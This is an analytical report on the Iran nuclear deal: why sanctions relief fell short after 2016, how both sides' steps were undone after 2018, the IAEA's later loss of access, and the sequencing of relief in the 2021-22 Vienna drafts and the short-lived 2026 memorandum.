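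Most US relief rested on waivers that the government had to renew every few months, but a gas field or a factory takes years to repay its investors. In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency after campaigning against the deal, a ten-year extension of the Iran Sanctions Act became law. It kept existing penalties available to the next president without adding new ones. The rial fell sharply at the end of that year, which the IMF attributed to seasonal factors and growing uncertainty over sanctions. In January 2018, the Trump administration renewed the waivers for 120 days while seeking substantial changes to the deal.

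Trump's election cannot explain the shortfall in the first ten months of sanctions relief, because large banks were already refusing Iranian business then. The election probably affected long-term investment more than trade, since an oil cargo can be loaded and paid for within one waiver period.

Lower oil prices also reduced what Iran gained from sanctions relief. The IMF estimated that sanctions had cost Iran $185 billion in lost revenue and that lower prices since September 2014 had cost it another $166 billion. Iran's average export price fell from about $79 a barrel in 2014/15 to $42 in 2016/17. At the earlier price, its crude exports in the first full year of relief would have brought in about $62 billion instead of $33 billion. The powers had never promised a price, but Iranians who compared 2017 with the years before sanctions would still have noticed the difference.

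### The aircraft orders

Passenger aircraft were the most visible benefit the deal offered. Iran's airlines were flying some of the oldest jets in commercial service, and their aircraft orders had to clear every obstacle in turn.

| Date | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Provisional agreement with Iran Air for 118 aircraft | |
| June 2016 | | Provisional agreement with Iran Air |
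| September 2016 | First US licence | US licence |
| December 2016 | Contract for 100 aircraft | Contract for 80 aircraft, $16.6 billion at list prices |
| January–March 2017 | Three aircraft delivered | |
| May 2018 | 97 outstanding when the US announced it would revoke the licences | 80 outstanding |

Airbus is a European company, but it needed OFAC's permission to sell aircraft to Iran, as Boeing did, because US export rules apply to aircraft with at least 10% American parts by value. The US government was itself responsible for the eight-month delay between Implementation Day and 21 September 2016, when OFAC issued the first licences.

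A licence allowed Airbus to sell, but Iran Air still had to pay. Airlines seldom buy a fleet with cash. They borrow against the aircraft or rent jets from a leasing company. Many lessors had American owners, lenders or staff, and the large banks that lend on aircraft had stayed out of Iran. In November 2016 the US House of Representatives also passed a bill to stop the Treasury from licensing American banks to finance the sales. It never became law, but lenders could see that Congress was hostile to the sales.

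Iran Air received an Airbus A321 in January 2017 and two larger A330s that March, but no more Airbus jets after that. ATR, a French-Italian maker of smaller propeller aircraft, sold Iran Air 20 planes in April 2017 and had delivered 13 by August 2018, the last five just before the first US sanctions returned. An ATR costs a fraction as much as a wide-body jet, so Iran could pay for it more easily.

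Iran Air therefore received 16 of the 200 aircraft it had ordered from the three makers. That count understates the relief, because large aircraft take years to build and Boeing's first deliveries were not due until 2018. Some of the 180 large jets would have arrived later if the licences had stayed in force. But more than a year after signing, Iran Air had not arranged financing for most of them, and it is doubtful that the full order would ever have gone through.

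### Attempts to reassure the banks

The US government noticed the problem within weeks and tried several remedies. Kerry met European bankers in London in May 2016 and told them they could do legitimate business with Iran. On 19 May he and the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, with the EU's Mogherini, stated publicly that they would not stand in the way of permitted business. OFAC kept answering questions, and in October 2016 it addressed three that banks had raised:

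- A foreign bank could handle dollars for Iran as long as no part of the transaction touched the US financial system.
- A bank did not have to repeat the checks that its customer had already made on an Iranian partner.
- A foreign firm would not necessarily face sanctions for dealing with a company in which a blacklisted person held a minority share, though OFAC advised caution.

These answers removed some doubts but not the main one, which was that the next administration could read the rules differently. The guidance also did not bind New York State's banking regulator, which had extracted its own settlements from foreign banks. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, rejected Kerry's message in the Wall Street Journal on the day of the London meeting. He had run the Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran before joining the bank. He pointed out that Washington was urging European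 banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do, and said HSBC would take no new Iranian business.

The law was not the only thing keeping banks away from Iranian business, and the clearest example came from Oman. Iran held about $5.7 billion in Omani rials at Bank Muscat and wanted euros, and the easiest route was to exchange the rials for dollars first. In February 2016 OFAC licensed that single conversion through the US financial system. According to a US Senate subcommittee report published in 2018, OFAC then encouraged two American banks to carry it out, but both declined. Despite the license and the government's encouragement, they judged that the business was not worth the risk to their reputations.

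European governments tried to work around the large banks. Iran had paid its arrears to foreign export credit agencies, the public bodies that insure exporters against non-payment, so the agencies could offer new cover. In September 2017 the Austrian bank Oberbank agreed a framework for up to €1 billion of project loans, and in January 2018 the Italian state agency Invitalia signed one for up to €5 billion. Framework agreements set general terms and leave each loan to be negotiated separately, so little money could move before May 2018. Even if lent in full, these sums would have been small compared with the funding Iran wanted for oil and gas.

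### Two readings of the promise

Khamenei said in March 2016 that the Americans had lifted sanctions only on paper. A month later Seif complained in Washington that Iran had gained almost nothing. They argued that Iran had taken physical steps in return for an economic opening that worked in practice, and that the United States had kept enough sanctions and threats in place to frighten banks away from lawful business.

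American officials replied that they had done everything on the list. In May 2016 Stephen Mull, who coordinated US implementation of the deal, told the Senate that "the JCPOA has been implemented by all participants", according to Rauf. Iran was accusing the United States of breaking the spirit of the deal, and President Obama had made a similar charge against Iran in April. He said it was keeping to the letter of the agreement but harming its spirit with provocative acts, such as missile tests, that scared business off.

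The wording of the sanctions annex favours the American reading. The JCPOA lists activities that "will be allowed" from Implementation Day, including new correspondent accounts between Iranian and EU banks, but it does not require any bank to open one. Under a footnote, the primary sanctions generally stay in place. Iran's negotiators had accepted that text, and Iranian banks could have worked out what it meant for dollar payments.

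Iran has better support in the main agreement. In paragraph 26 the United States promised its "best efforts in good faith" to prevent interference with Iran's "full benefit" from the lifting of sanctions. In paragraph 29 the United States, the EU and the European states promised to avoid policies specifically intended to harm the normalisation of trade with Iran. These are vague promises about conduct. The Obama administration's guidance, bank meetings and Omani licence look like an honest effort to keep them, even if the aircraft licences were slow. Publicly discouraging companies from dealing with Iran would be much harder to defend under paragraph 29, and from 2017 Iran accused the Trump administration of doing that.

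It would be too strong to say that the United States had broken the deal by January 2017. But Iran could conclude that it had made a poor bargain without proving a breach, and its leaders had told the public to expect far more than the text guaranteed.

### Inspectors on one side only

The IAEA checked forty points before Iran received the main relief, but nobody made comparable checks on the relief itself. Governments published their legal acts, but no agency reported each quarter on how much money Iran could move, how many banks would handle its payments or how long licences took. The IMF, which had no role in the deal, collected some of these numbers for its own purposes.

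Paragraph 24 of the deal let Iran ask for consultations if it believed a remaining sanction was preventing full relief, and the Joint Commission had a working group on sanctions. Iran protested to the Commission about the extension of the Iran Sanctions Act, and the Commission discussed this in January 2017. The United States answered that the law did not affect the relief, which was correct as long as the waivers continued. With no agreed measure of relief, the parties could only argue about whether the legal acts were in place.

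A measure of how much relief Iran received would have been difficult to write into the deal. An inspector who finds 5,061 centrifuges at Natanz, one over the deal's limit, knows that Iran is responsible. But if a German bank refuses an Iranian payment, the reason may be a US fine, Iran's money-laundering laws, the customer's ownership or the bank's own commercial judgement. The powers would not have agreed to answer for all of these, and they could not order private banks to lend.

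The governments lifting sanctions could have accepted checks on the parts of relief they controlled. A neutral body could have measured how long OFAC took to issue licences, counted the requests it refused, and tested whether Iran could transfer a sample payment from each country that held its money. Regular reports on these checks would have shown in 2016 which delays came from governments and which from Iran's own banks, though they would not have persuaded HSBC to do business with Iran. Iran made verified relief a central demand when talks on reviving the deal began in 2021.

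## How each side's steps were undone after 2018

Early in 2018 both sides were still carrying out the deal, and either could stop. The United States could restore its sanctions by presidential decision alone, while Iran would have to reconnect centrifuges and enrich new uranium to reverse its steps.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected that its limits were weak and would expire, and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited the weapons files that Israel had presented a week earlier, but the IAEA had not reported that Iran was breaking any limit. *Assessing The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Iran Deal*, by Cortright, a peace researcher who supports the deal, collects the official findings. The State Department had reported in April 2018 that Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and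 fully implementing the JCPOA". The IAEA's first report after the withdrawal put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 123.9 kg, its heavy water at 120.3 tonnes and its enrichment at no more than 3.67%. The stock figure excludes fluorine, and the 300 kg cap is about 203 kg when measured the same way.

The United States also left without using the deal's dispute procedure or snapback. It tried to use snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the 15 Security Council members objected that it could no longer do so because it had left the deal.

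### Ninety days, then 180

The US Treasury gave foreign companies either 90 or 180 days to wind up their business in Iran. On 7 August 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on trade in gold and other metals, on Iran's car industry and on sales of dollar banknotes to the Iranian government. It also cancelled the licences for aircraft, carpets and foodstuffs. On 5 November it restored the sanctions on oil, shipping, insurance and banking, and put more than 700 names on its sanctions list.

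Many companies began withdrawing from Iran before the deadlines. Eight days after Trump's speech, the French oil company Total said it would abandon a large gas project there unless Washington exempted it, and it had left by late August. The carmaker PSA, which owned Peugeot, began suspending its Iranian ventures in June. The EU responded with a regulation that forbade European companies to obey the restored sanctions. But a company could say it was leaving for commercial reasons, and few were willing to risk their American business. The Europeans also set up a payment channel, INSTEX, which completed its first transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020.

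Iran was exporting about 2.5 million barrels of crude oil a day in the spring of 2018. In November the United States allowed eight buyers to continue for six months, but Greece, Italy and Taiwan had stopped buying. Washington ended the exemptions on 2 May 2019, and that summer exports were below 500,000 barrels a day, according to tanker-tracking estimates.

Relief had been much slower to arrive than it was to disappear, as the eight-month wait for the first aircraft licences had shown.

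### Iran's year of compliance without the United States

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal. Its stock of enriched uranium grew to about 174 kg by May 2019, still under the cap. Iran could have reconnected its stored centrifuges at any time, and its choice to wait counts against the view that it only wanted an excuse to break out.

The delay does not prove that Iran would have kept the deal indefinitely. Iran was still selling some oil under the American exemptions, and the UN sanctions would stay lifted as long as it gave the Europeans no reason to restore them. It also had a reason to wait for the 2020 US election. On 8 May 2019, six days after the oil exemptions ended, Iran announced it would no longer observe the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water. The United States had already threatened sanctions on anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium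 in exchange for natural uranium, or stored its surplus heavy water. Iran could still have stayed within the caps by diluting uranium or cutting production, but Washington had closed the export route written into the deal.

Iran gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking, and then dropped further limits at roughly two-month intervals.

| Date | Limit | What the IAEA found or Iran did |
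|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 300 kg of enriched UF6 (about 203 kg of uranium) | 205 kg of uranium |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enrichment to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Small-scale research on advanced centrifuges, with no product collected | More machines installed and enriched uranium collected from them |
| 9 November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Enrichment under way |
| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enrichment to 20% at Fordow |
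| 23 February 2021 | Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring | Iran stopped applying both |
| 17 April 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enrichment to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant |
| June 2022 | IAEA equipment installed for the deal | Iran had it removed |

Iran's early breaches were small and easy to undo. Iran said it would reverse them if it got its benefits back, and it let inspectors watch, since a breach could pressure the Europeans only if they knew about it. Iran dropped the last limits on its enrichment work in January 2020, two days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, but it kept admitting inspectors under the deal for another year.

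Iran's parliament passed a law in response to the killing in November 2020 of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's old nuclear weapons programme. The law ordered 20% enrichment and required the government to cut back inspections unless oil and banking relief returned. For 16 months after February 2021, Iran left some of the IAEA's cameras running but kept the recordings, which it promised to hand over once sanctions were lifted. It then had the cameras taken down, and the IAEA never got the recordings.

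By 13 June 2025 Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, almost 49 times the cap, according to the IAEA's report of September 2025. It also had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades at its three working enrichment plants, slightly more machines than before the deal. Much of Iran's enrichment capacity came from newly built advanced models, which enrich several times faster than the IR-1s stored in Hall B. Monitoring of the centrifuge workshops, which Iran had ended in February 2021, was therefore more important than the seals on the stored machines.

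### How long each reversal took

| Step | Time to reverse | What nobody could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus centrifuges in storage | About half a year from September 2019 for large advanced cascades to run again; total above the 2015 level by June 2025 | The powers cannot take back what Iranian engineers learned from running advanced machines |
| Enriched uranium sent to Russia | Under eight weeks to pass the cap; nearly five years to regain the 2015 weight | Iran had to repeat years of enrichment work |
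| Arak calandria | Iran had not started the reactor when Israel bombed it in June 2025 | The original vessel, and at least nine years of operation |
| Extra monitoring | One day to stop the inspections, 16 months more to remove the equipment | The IAEA's record of Iran's output of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate |
| US sanctions relief | 90 to 180 days | The United States could not recall money Iran had already received, and Iran could not recover lost contracts |

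The uranium row understates how quickly Iran recovered, because weight matters less than enrichment level. Iran's stock was still well below its 2015 weight in April 2022, when the White House said breakout time had fallen from about a year to a few weeks or less. By then Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, which it had never made before the deal. Except at Arak, the physical steps slowed Iran's return to its old position by a few years at most.

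Sanctions relief and monitoring ended fastest, and both are slow to rebuild. Banks that left Iran in 2018 have seen the United States withdraw relief once, so fewer of them would probably return if it promised relief again. Inspectors who return to a workshop can count the machines there, but they cannot know how many were removed while they were away.

### Front-loaded relief and paper promises

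American critics of the deal, including Trump, said that Iran received its relief at the start in exchange for limits that would expire. Most of the relief did come on a single day, and the money could not be taken back. Besides the roughly $30 billion of released funds, Iran earned about $60 billion more from oil and gas over the next two Iranian years than it would have at the 2015/16 level.

But the powers kept the leverage that the critics had also feared they would lose by lifting sanctions. By restoring sanctions, the United States cut Iran's oil exports by around four-fifths within about a year, even though every other party to the deal opposed the move. Trump did not get the better agreement he wanted, because Iran responded by enriching more uranium.

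The expiry dates did not cause the collapse either. If both sides had kept the deal, Iran would still have been limited in June 2025 to a stockpile of about 203 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran could have lawfully built a large enrichment programme in the 2030s, but the deal ended too early for anyone to learn whether a longer agreement would have followed.

Iranian critics made the opposite complaint, that their government had given up physical equipment in return for promises. The American side of the exchange supports their complaint, because the president could stop waiving the sanctions without anyone's consent, and by then Iran had already given up the calandria and its uranium.

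But the complaint goes too far in treating Iran's steps as wholly physical. After January 2016 Iran's main contribution was a promise to stay within limits, which it could also withdraw by announcement. It kept the money and recovered most of what it had removed, often in a more advanced form. The calandria was the only large item it could not replace. The critics were right about the difference in speed. The United States could do serious economic damage in six months, while Iran needed about two years from its first breach to reach 60% enrichment. A party that expects the other to leave would want to delay the steps that take it longest to reverse, or demand something equally hard to reverse in return. The cash Iran received was the only part of the relief that was that hard to reverse.

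### What inspectors can see now

The IAEA's latest report, GOV/2026/63 of 13 November 2026, still relies on an estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day Israel attacked in June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and worked out the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operation. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives the usual estimate of ten weapons if Iran enriched the material further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western powers believed most of the stock had survived.

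No inspector has seen it since. In the November report, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA also cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that printed the report in Persian, stresses in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) that this does not prove diversion to weapons. That reading is correct, since the IAEA is describing what it does not know.

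Inspectors' access has narrowed even at sites that were not bombed. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Iran admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant still under construction, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Since the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June, September and October. According to Tabnak's text, Iran did not let them into the Tehran Research Reactor or a nearby laboratory complex, despite repeated notices of planned inspections.

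The IAEA is most concerned about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran announced it on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began. According to the November report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to report the plant earlier, but Iran had stopped applying it in February 2021.

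If inspectors returned, they would find it easier to account for the uranium than the centrifuges, because they know how much uranium to look for. They could weigh and sample whatever Iran showed them and compare it with 440.9 kg, though material buried or scattered by the bombing could leave a gap that nobody can explain. They have no reliable starting number for the centrifuges, and the IAEA has said it will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many Iran has made.

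*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's board on 19 November and said no technical obstacle prevented a visit. Iran had written to the agency on 3 November that Trump's threats of further strikes made normal inspections impossible. Grossi has proposed gradual steps and a review of the inspection agreement he signed with Iran in Cairo in September 2025, which Iran cancelled two months later. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to the attacked sites until it condemned the strikes. *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (Republic World, 2026) reports that Tehran will discuss inspecting the sites only as part of a final agreement and after Washington takes practical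 steps towards lifting sanctions.

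## Later attempts at a different order: Vienna 2021–22 and the 2026 memorandum

After 2018, Iran's leaders no longer wanted to go first. At the Vienna talks in 2021 and 2022, they asked for sanctions relief before any nuclear step and for the right to check that it had arrived. The talks produced a phased draft that nobody signed. In June 2026, in the fourth month of a war, the United States signed a memorandum that put much of the relief first. The memorandum lasted about three weeks.

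### Who should return first

President Biden wanted Iran to return to strict compliance before the United States rejoined the deal, according to DW's *Iran's supreme leader demands US lift all sanctions*. In a speech on 7 February 2021, Ali Khamenei demanded the opposite order: Iran would return to its limits only after the United States had lifted every sanction "in practice not in words" and Iran had verified this. He called this policy "irrevocable", according to the Washington Institute's English version of the speech.

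Iran's foreign minister, Zarif, had just suggested that both sides return to the deal at the same time, with the EU as go-between. IranWire reports that Washington did not accept this and that Khamenei's speech undercut it at home. In March, in remarks collected by The Iran Primer, Zarif said the US president would have to cancel the executive orders and waive the sanctions laws, and OFAC would have to let money and oil move. Iran would then comply "immediately", he said, because its own steps took no time. Iran could stop 20% enrichment that quickly, but in 2015 it had needed about three months to remove its surplus centrifuges.

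When the Vienna talks opened in April 2021, the Americans offered a mutual return to compliance in agreed steps. Iran would not meet them directly, so the other parties carried messages between the two delegations.

### How long does it take to check sanctions relief?

Sadeghi (2021), in *Iran's key demands for the revival of the JCPOA*, traces Khamenei's demand to the lack of any check on the relief after 2016 and ranks the demand as the most important of Iran's five. But Iranian officials disagreed about what to check. President Rouhani said the check would take a few hours. Members of parliament said it would take three to six months, because they wanted to see oil exports back at their old level, free access to the revenue and normal banking relations.

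Confirming that the legal acts were in force would take only a few hours. Parliament wanted to measure their results, which depended largely on foreign refiners and banks. If Iran had applied parliament's test in July 2016, six months after the main relief began, oil exports might have passed, but banking would have failed because the large banks were still avoiding Iran. The United States could therefore have failed the test without withholding anything it had promised. Iran would also have judged the results itself, with no neutral body in a role like the IAEA's.

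A long check would also have been worse for the powers than for Iran. Sadeghi expected Iran to continue its nuclear work until the negotiations ended, and from April 2021 that work included 60% enrichment. He cites reports that the American delegation accepted a two-day check, which Iran rejected as a formality.

Some of Iran's other requests more directly addressed the reasons banks had given for refusing its business. The parliament's research centre wanted OFAC's waivers to last at least until October 2025, instead of a few months at a time. It also wanted Washington to withdraw the official warnings that marked Iran's economy as a high risk for money laundering. A government can do both on its own, and outsiders can easily check whether it has. The second request was harder to grant, because Iran had still not passed all the anti-money-laundering reforms it had promised.

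### The phased drafts of 2022

By February 2022 the negotiators had largely set aside the question of who went first and divided the return into phases. *Iran Nuclear Deal Draft Puts Prisoners, Enrichment, Cash First, Oil Comes Later* (Murphy, Hafezi and Irish, 2022) describes a draft in which Iran would first stop enriching above 5% and release Western prisoners, and the United States would unfreeze $7 billion of Iranian money held in South Korean banks. The main lifting of sanctions would start only after both sides had confirmed those measures (Murphy, 2022). American waivers for oil exports and Iran's return to the 3.67% enrichment cap would follow, and the process would end with a "Re-Implementation Day" one to three months after the agreement.

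Under this order, Iran would have cut back its enrichment before it could legally sell oil. That was far from the order Khamenei had called irrevocable a year earlier, and closer to the interim deal of 2013.

The EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, presented a "final text" in August 2022, DW reported. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz later published what it said was this draft, without naming its source, according to Worthy News' *Iran deal draft reportedly includes 4 phases*. The table follows Ben-Yishai's *European draft of Iran nuclear deal leaves critical matters unresolved*, an Israeli analysis hostile to the deal.

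| Phase | Iran's steps | US steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, on signing | Exchange prisoners, stop enriching above 20% and build no new centrifuges | Exchange prisoners, free frozen funds and lift sanctions on some individuals |
| 2 | Stop enriching above 5% | Allow one sale of 50 million barrels of oil, and talks on energy and aviation contracts |
| 3, day 120 | Hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and a little at up to 20%; admit inspectors fully | Lift the remaining nuclear sanctions |
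| 4, day 165 | Dismantle some of the centrifuges installed since 2018 | End the embargo on conventional arms and license some trade with Americans |

The accounts differ on the opening freeze, since the Haaretz version reportedly had Iran stopping all enrichment at once. The oil sale was a limited concession, because 50 million barrels was about 20 days of exports at Iran's spring 2018 rate.

Ben-Yishai objected that the United States would lift sanctions faster than Iran undid its programme. By his own account, this is true of the centrifuges, which Iran would dismantle 45 days after the main relief. The objection is less convincing on uranium, because Iran would have had to cut its stock to 300 kg by the day the sanctions ended. He also wrote that the IAEA could not inspect Iran's sites for the first four months. But inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants in 2022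 under its ordinary safeguards agreement. They had lost the extra monitoring, including at the centrifuge workshops, so Iran could have hidden new centrifuges more easily than uranium during those months.

### Why the Vienna talks failed

Iran's remaining demands in August 2022 mostly concerned what would happen after sanctions relief. The Middle East Policy Council's *Iran Responds to the EU's Draft Nuclear Deal* lists three: a guarantee that no US president could unilaterally withdraw from the deal, the removal of the Revolutionary Guard from the US terrorist list, and an end to the IAEA's inquiry into uranium particles at undeclared sites. As a compromise, the EU had proposed that the IAEA close the inquiry if Iran gave credible explanations before the deal took effect again.

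On 15 August Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, said his government did not want a deal that would fail after "40 days, two months or three months", according to The Iran Primer. Iran reportedly asked for Western companies to be shielded from sanctions if the United States left the deal again. Ben-Yishai reports that Washington rejected this and that Iran would instead have received an assurance that the United States would stay for at least two years. After the American reply, Amir-Abdollahian asked for "stronger guarantees", DW reported.

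Verification could not have met that demand. A two-day or six-month check would have told Iran whether relief had arrived, but Iran's largest loss came in 2018, when the United States withdrew relief already in force. An American president can promise restraint only for his own term. The nearest substitute would have been giving companies longer to finish their contracts than the 90 or 180 days allowed in 2018, which would at least have slowed a US withdrawal.

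In September 2022 France, Germany and the United Kingdom said that Iran had reopened the issue of the IAEA inquiry, and the talks lapsed. Iran's crackdown on protesters that autumn and its supply of drones to Russia then made a deal harder for Western governments to defend. No single demand can explain the failure, because more than one was still unresolved when the talks lapsed.

### What the 2026 memorandum put first

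President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June 2026, Trump in Versailles and Pezeshkian in Tehran. Mojtaba Khamenei, who became Iran's supreme leader after Ali Khamenei died in the strikes of 28 February, said he had permitted the signing despite holding a "different view". NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces the memorandum's 14 paragraphs from a leaked copy. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the version that a US official read to reporters, which matches the leaked copy in substance.

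Some duties began when the memorandum was signed. Under paragraph 10, the US Treasury would "immediately" waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports and on the banking, insurance and shipping they needed, until the two sides ended the sanctions. Under paragraph 11, the United States would make Iran's frozen funds "fully available for use", payable to anyone Iran's central bank chose, although the two sides still had to agree on how to release them. The United States would also start lifting its naval blockade at once and finish within 30 days. In return, Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days.

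The negotiators left nearly all the nuclear terms for a final deal, which they gave themselves 60 days to conclude. Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was and the United States would impose no new sanctions. The two sides would agree on a way to dispose of Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. They would discuss enrichment later. The United States promised to end all its sanctions, including primary ones, on a schedule set in the final deal.

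The memorandum's minimum did not include a target level for the dilution. If Iran diluted its estimated 440.9 kg of 60% uranium to 5% with natural uranium, it would have about 6.1 tonnes of product, some 30 times the weight of enriched uranium the JCPOA let it hold. The material would be much further from weapons grade, but if Iran kept it, it would still have a large stock to enrich further. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump still seemed to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it.

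Under paragraph 13 of the 2026 memorandum, talks on the nuclear terms would start only after both sides had begun to carry out the paragraphs on the fighting, the blockade, the strait, the oil waivers and the frozen funds, and only while they continued to do so. The United States therefore had to begin relief before nuclear talks could start, whereas in 2015 Iran had to finish its nuclear steps before it got relief.

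### "Entirely performance-based"

American officials described the memorandum differently. According to Nephew, before the signing they had promised a "performance-based" deal that would give Iran relief only for steps it took, including the removal of its enriched uranium. Vice President JD Vance repeated that Iran received no unilateral benefits. When the Treasury revoked the oil licence on 7 July, a US official told CBS News that the deal was "entirely performance-based" and that Iran would benefit only from "good behavior".

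The wording gives this little support. Only the blockade was tied to a quantity, since the United States would lift it in proportion to the ship traffic Iran restored. The oil waivers had no such condition. The negotiators also named no one to decide whether Iran had met its commitments. They agreed only that a monitoring mechanism "will be established", and the two sides announced working groups on monitoring and disputes only after talks in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June.

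In practice, however, the officials could make the relief depend on Iran's conduct, because OFAC granted it through a licence that it could cancel. OFAC issued the licence, General License X, on 21 June, and it was due to expire on 21 August (*OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict*, The National Law Review). The United States could therefore judge Iran's performance on its own and without published criteria, which a verification gate would have prevented.

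The frozen money led to the same kind of dispute. On 22 June Vance said that the United States and Qatar would control the funds and that Iran could spend them on American corn, soy and wheat. Iran's ambassador in Geneva replied that Iran alone would decide, a position closer to paragraph 11. On 30 June Qatar said it had not transferred the $6 billion it held, according to Reuters' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026).

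### The dispute over inspectors

Inspectors had not seen Iran's most enriched uranium since June 2025, so nobody could establish the programme's "current status quo". In 2013 the negotiators had tied the freeze to a recent agency report, but this time there was no recent report to use.

Before the memorandum, Kelsey Davenport proposed in the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* that Iran and the United States set dates for Iran to report on its uranium and readmit inspectors. Some of the sanctions relief or frozen money would depend on Iran meeting those dates. The memorandum included no such dates. It mentioned the IAEA's inspectors only in the clause on dilution, which would take effect under the final deal.

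Even so, Vance said after the Swiss talks that the United States, Iran and the IAEA would discuss inspections that week. On 24 June Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said that inspections "will indeed take place" and that the agency would soon agree on dates and places with Iran. The same day Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites and that the final agreement would settle the matter. Gharibabadi read the memorandum more accurately. But Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to admit inspectors, so Grossi did not need the memorandum to ask for access.

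### How the fighting resumed

Within two weeks of the signing, the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back, though the delegations still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. On 7 July, after attacks on three tankers that Washington blamed on Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the Treasury cancelled the oil licence and American forces struck targets in Iran. Buyers had until 17 July to finish existing purchases, with the money going into a blocked account. Iran called the cancellation a breach of the memorandum. Its chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, also accused Israel of breaking the memorandum by attacking Lebanon, but Israel had not signed it and said it was not bound.

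Trump declared the agreement "over" that week, and the United States restored the blockade the following week, according to an Associated Press account in The Journal. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. Davenport (2026) concludes in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* that both sides had violated the ceasefire and had spent little of the 60 days on nuclear issues.

Each government blamed the other's conduct, but they also disagreed about what they had signed. Iran read the safe-passage clause as recognizing its right to manage the strait, and it fired on ships that it said were using an unapproved route. The United States and the Gulf states read the clause only as a duty to let ships through. The order of relief and nuclear steps probably did not cause the collapse, since the shipping dispute broke the deal before either side reached the nuclear steps. But the order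 did affect what followed, because the oil waivers came without a written condition. The United States could therefore present their cancellation as enforcement, and Iran could present it as a breach.

### Nephew's comparison with 2013, and its critics

In August 2026 Nephew drew three lessons from the 2013 deal, one of them about scope. That deal covered only the nuclear programme and some of the sanctions on it. The memorandum also covered Lebanon, the strait, the blockade and at least $300 billion for reconstruction, and it made promises on behalf of governments that had not signed it.

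His lesson on precision was that Iran's duties in 2013 were specific enough for inspectors to check, and the relief was small and closely controlled. In 2026 the relief was specific and very broad, while Iran's nuclear duties were vague. Because Iran had accepted the earlier controls, it treated trouble with payments in 2014 as a technical problem. In 2026 officials in Washington described limits on the money that were not in the memorandum, which gave Iran reason to see any delay as bad faith. The lesson on expectations follows from this, since the administration had promised the American public concessions that Iran had not made.

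The 2013 text had gaps too, but the parties filled them before either side had to act. In 2026 the oil licence came out four days after the signing, so the two sides were arguing over what the terms meant while ships were sailing and money was due.

Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Center told Reuters that the vagueness "reflected the difficulty of the issues". If he is right, clearer wording might have meant no memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Trump’s Iran Deal May Be Over*, saw the collapse as evidence that Iran's main aim was to control the strait, which better drafting would not have changed. FDD's *Ceasefire Collapse Restores U.S. Leverage as Sanctions, Strikes Weaken Iran’s Hand* (2026) blamed Iran's attacks and described the end of the relief as a gain for Washington.

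These objections weaken Nephew's case about the strait more than his case about the frozen funds. The two sides disagreed about who should run the strait, and a precise clause would have exposed the dispute earlier without settling it. The confusion over who controlled the funds was avoidable, because paragraph 11 was fairly clear and American officials contradicted it within a week. FDD's prediction about leverage had not come true by December. Iran had neither reopened the strait on American terms nor given up its uranium, though economic pressure may need longer to work.

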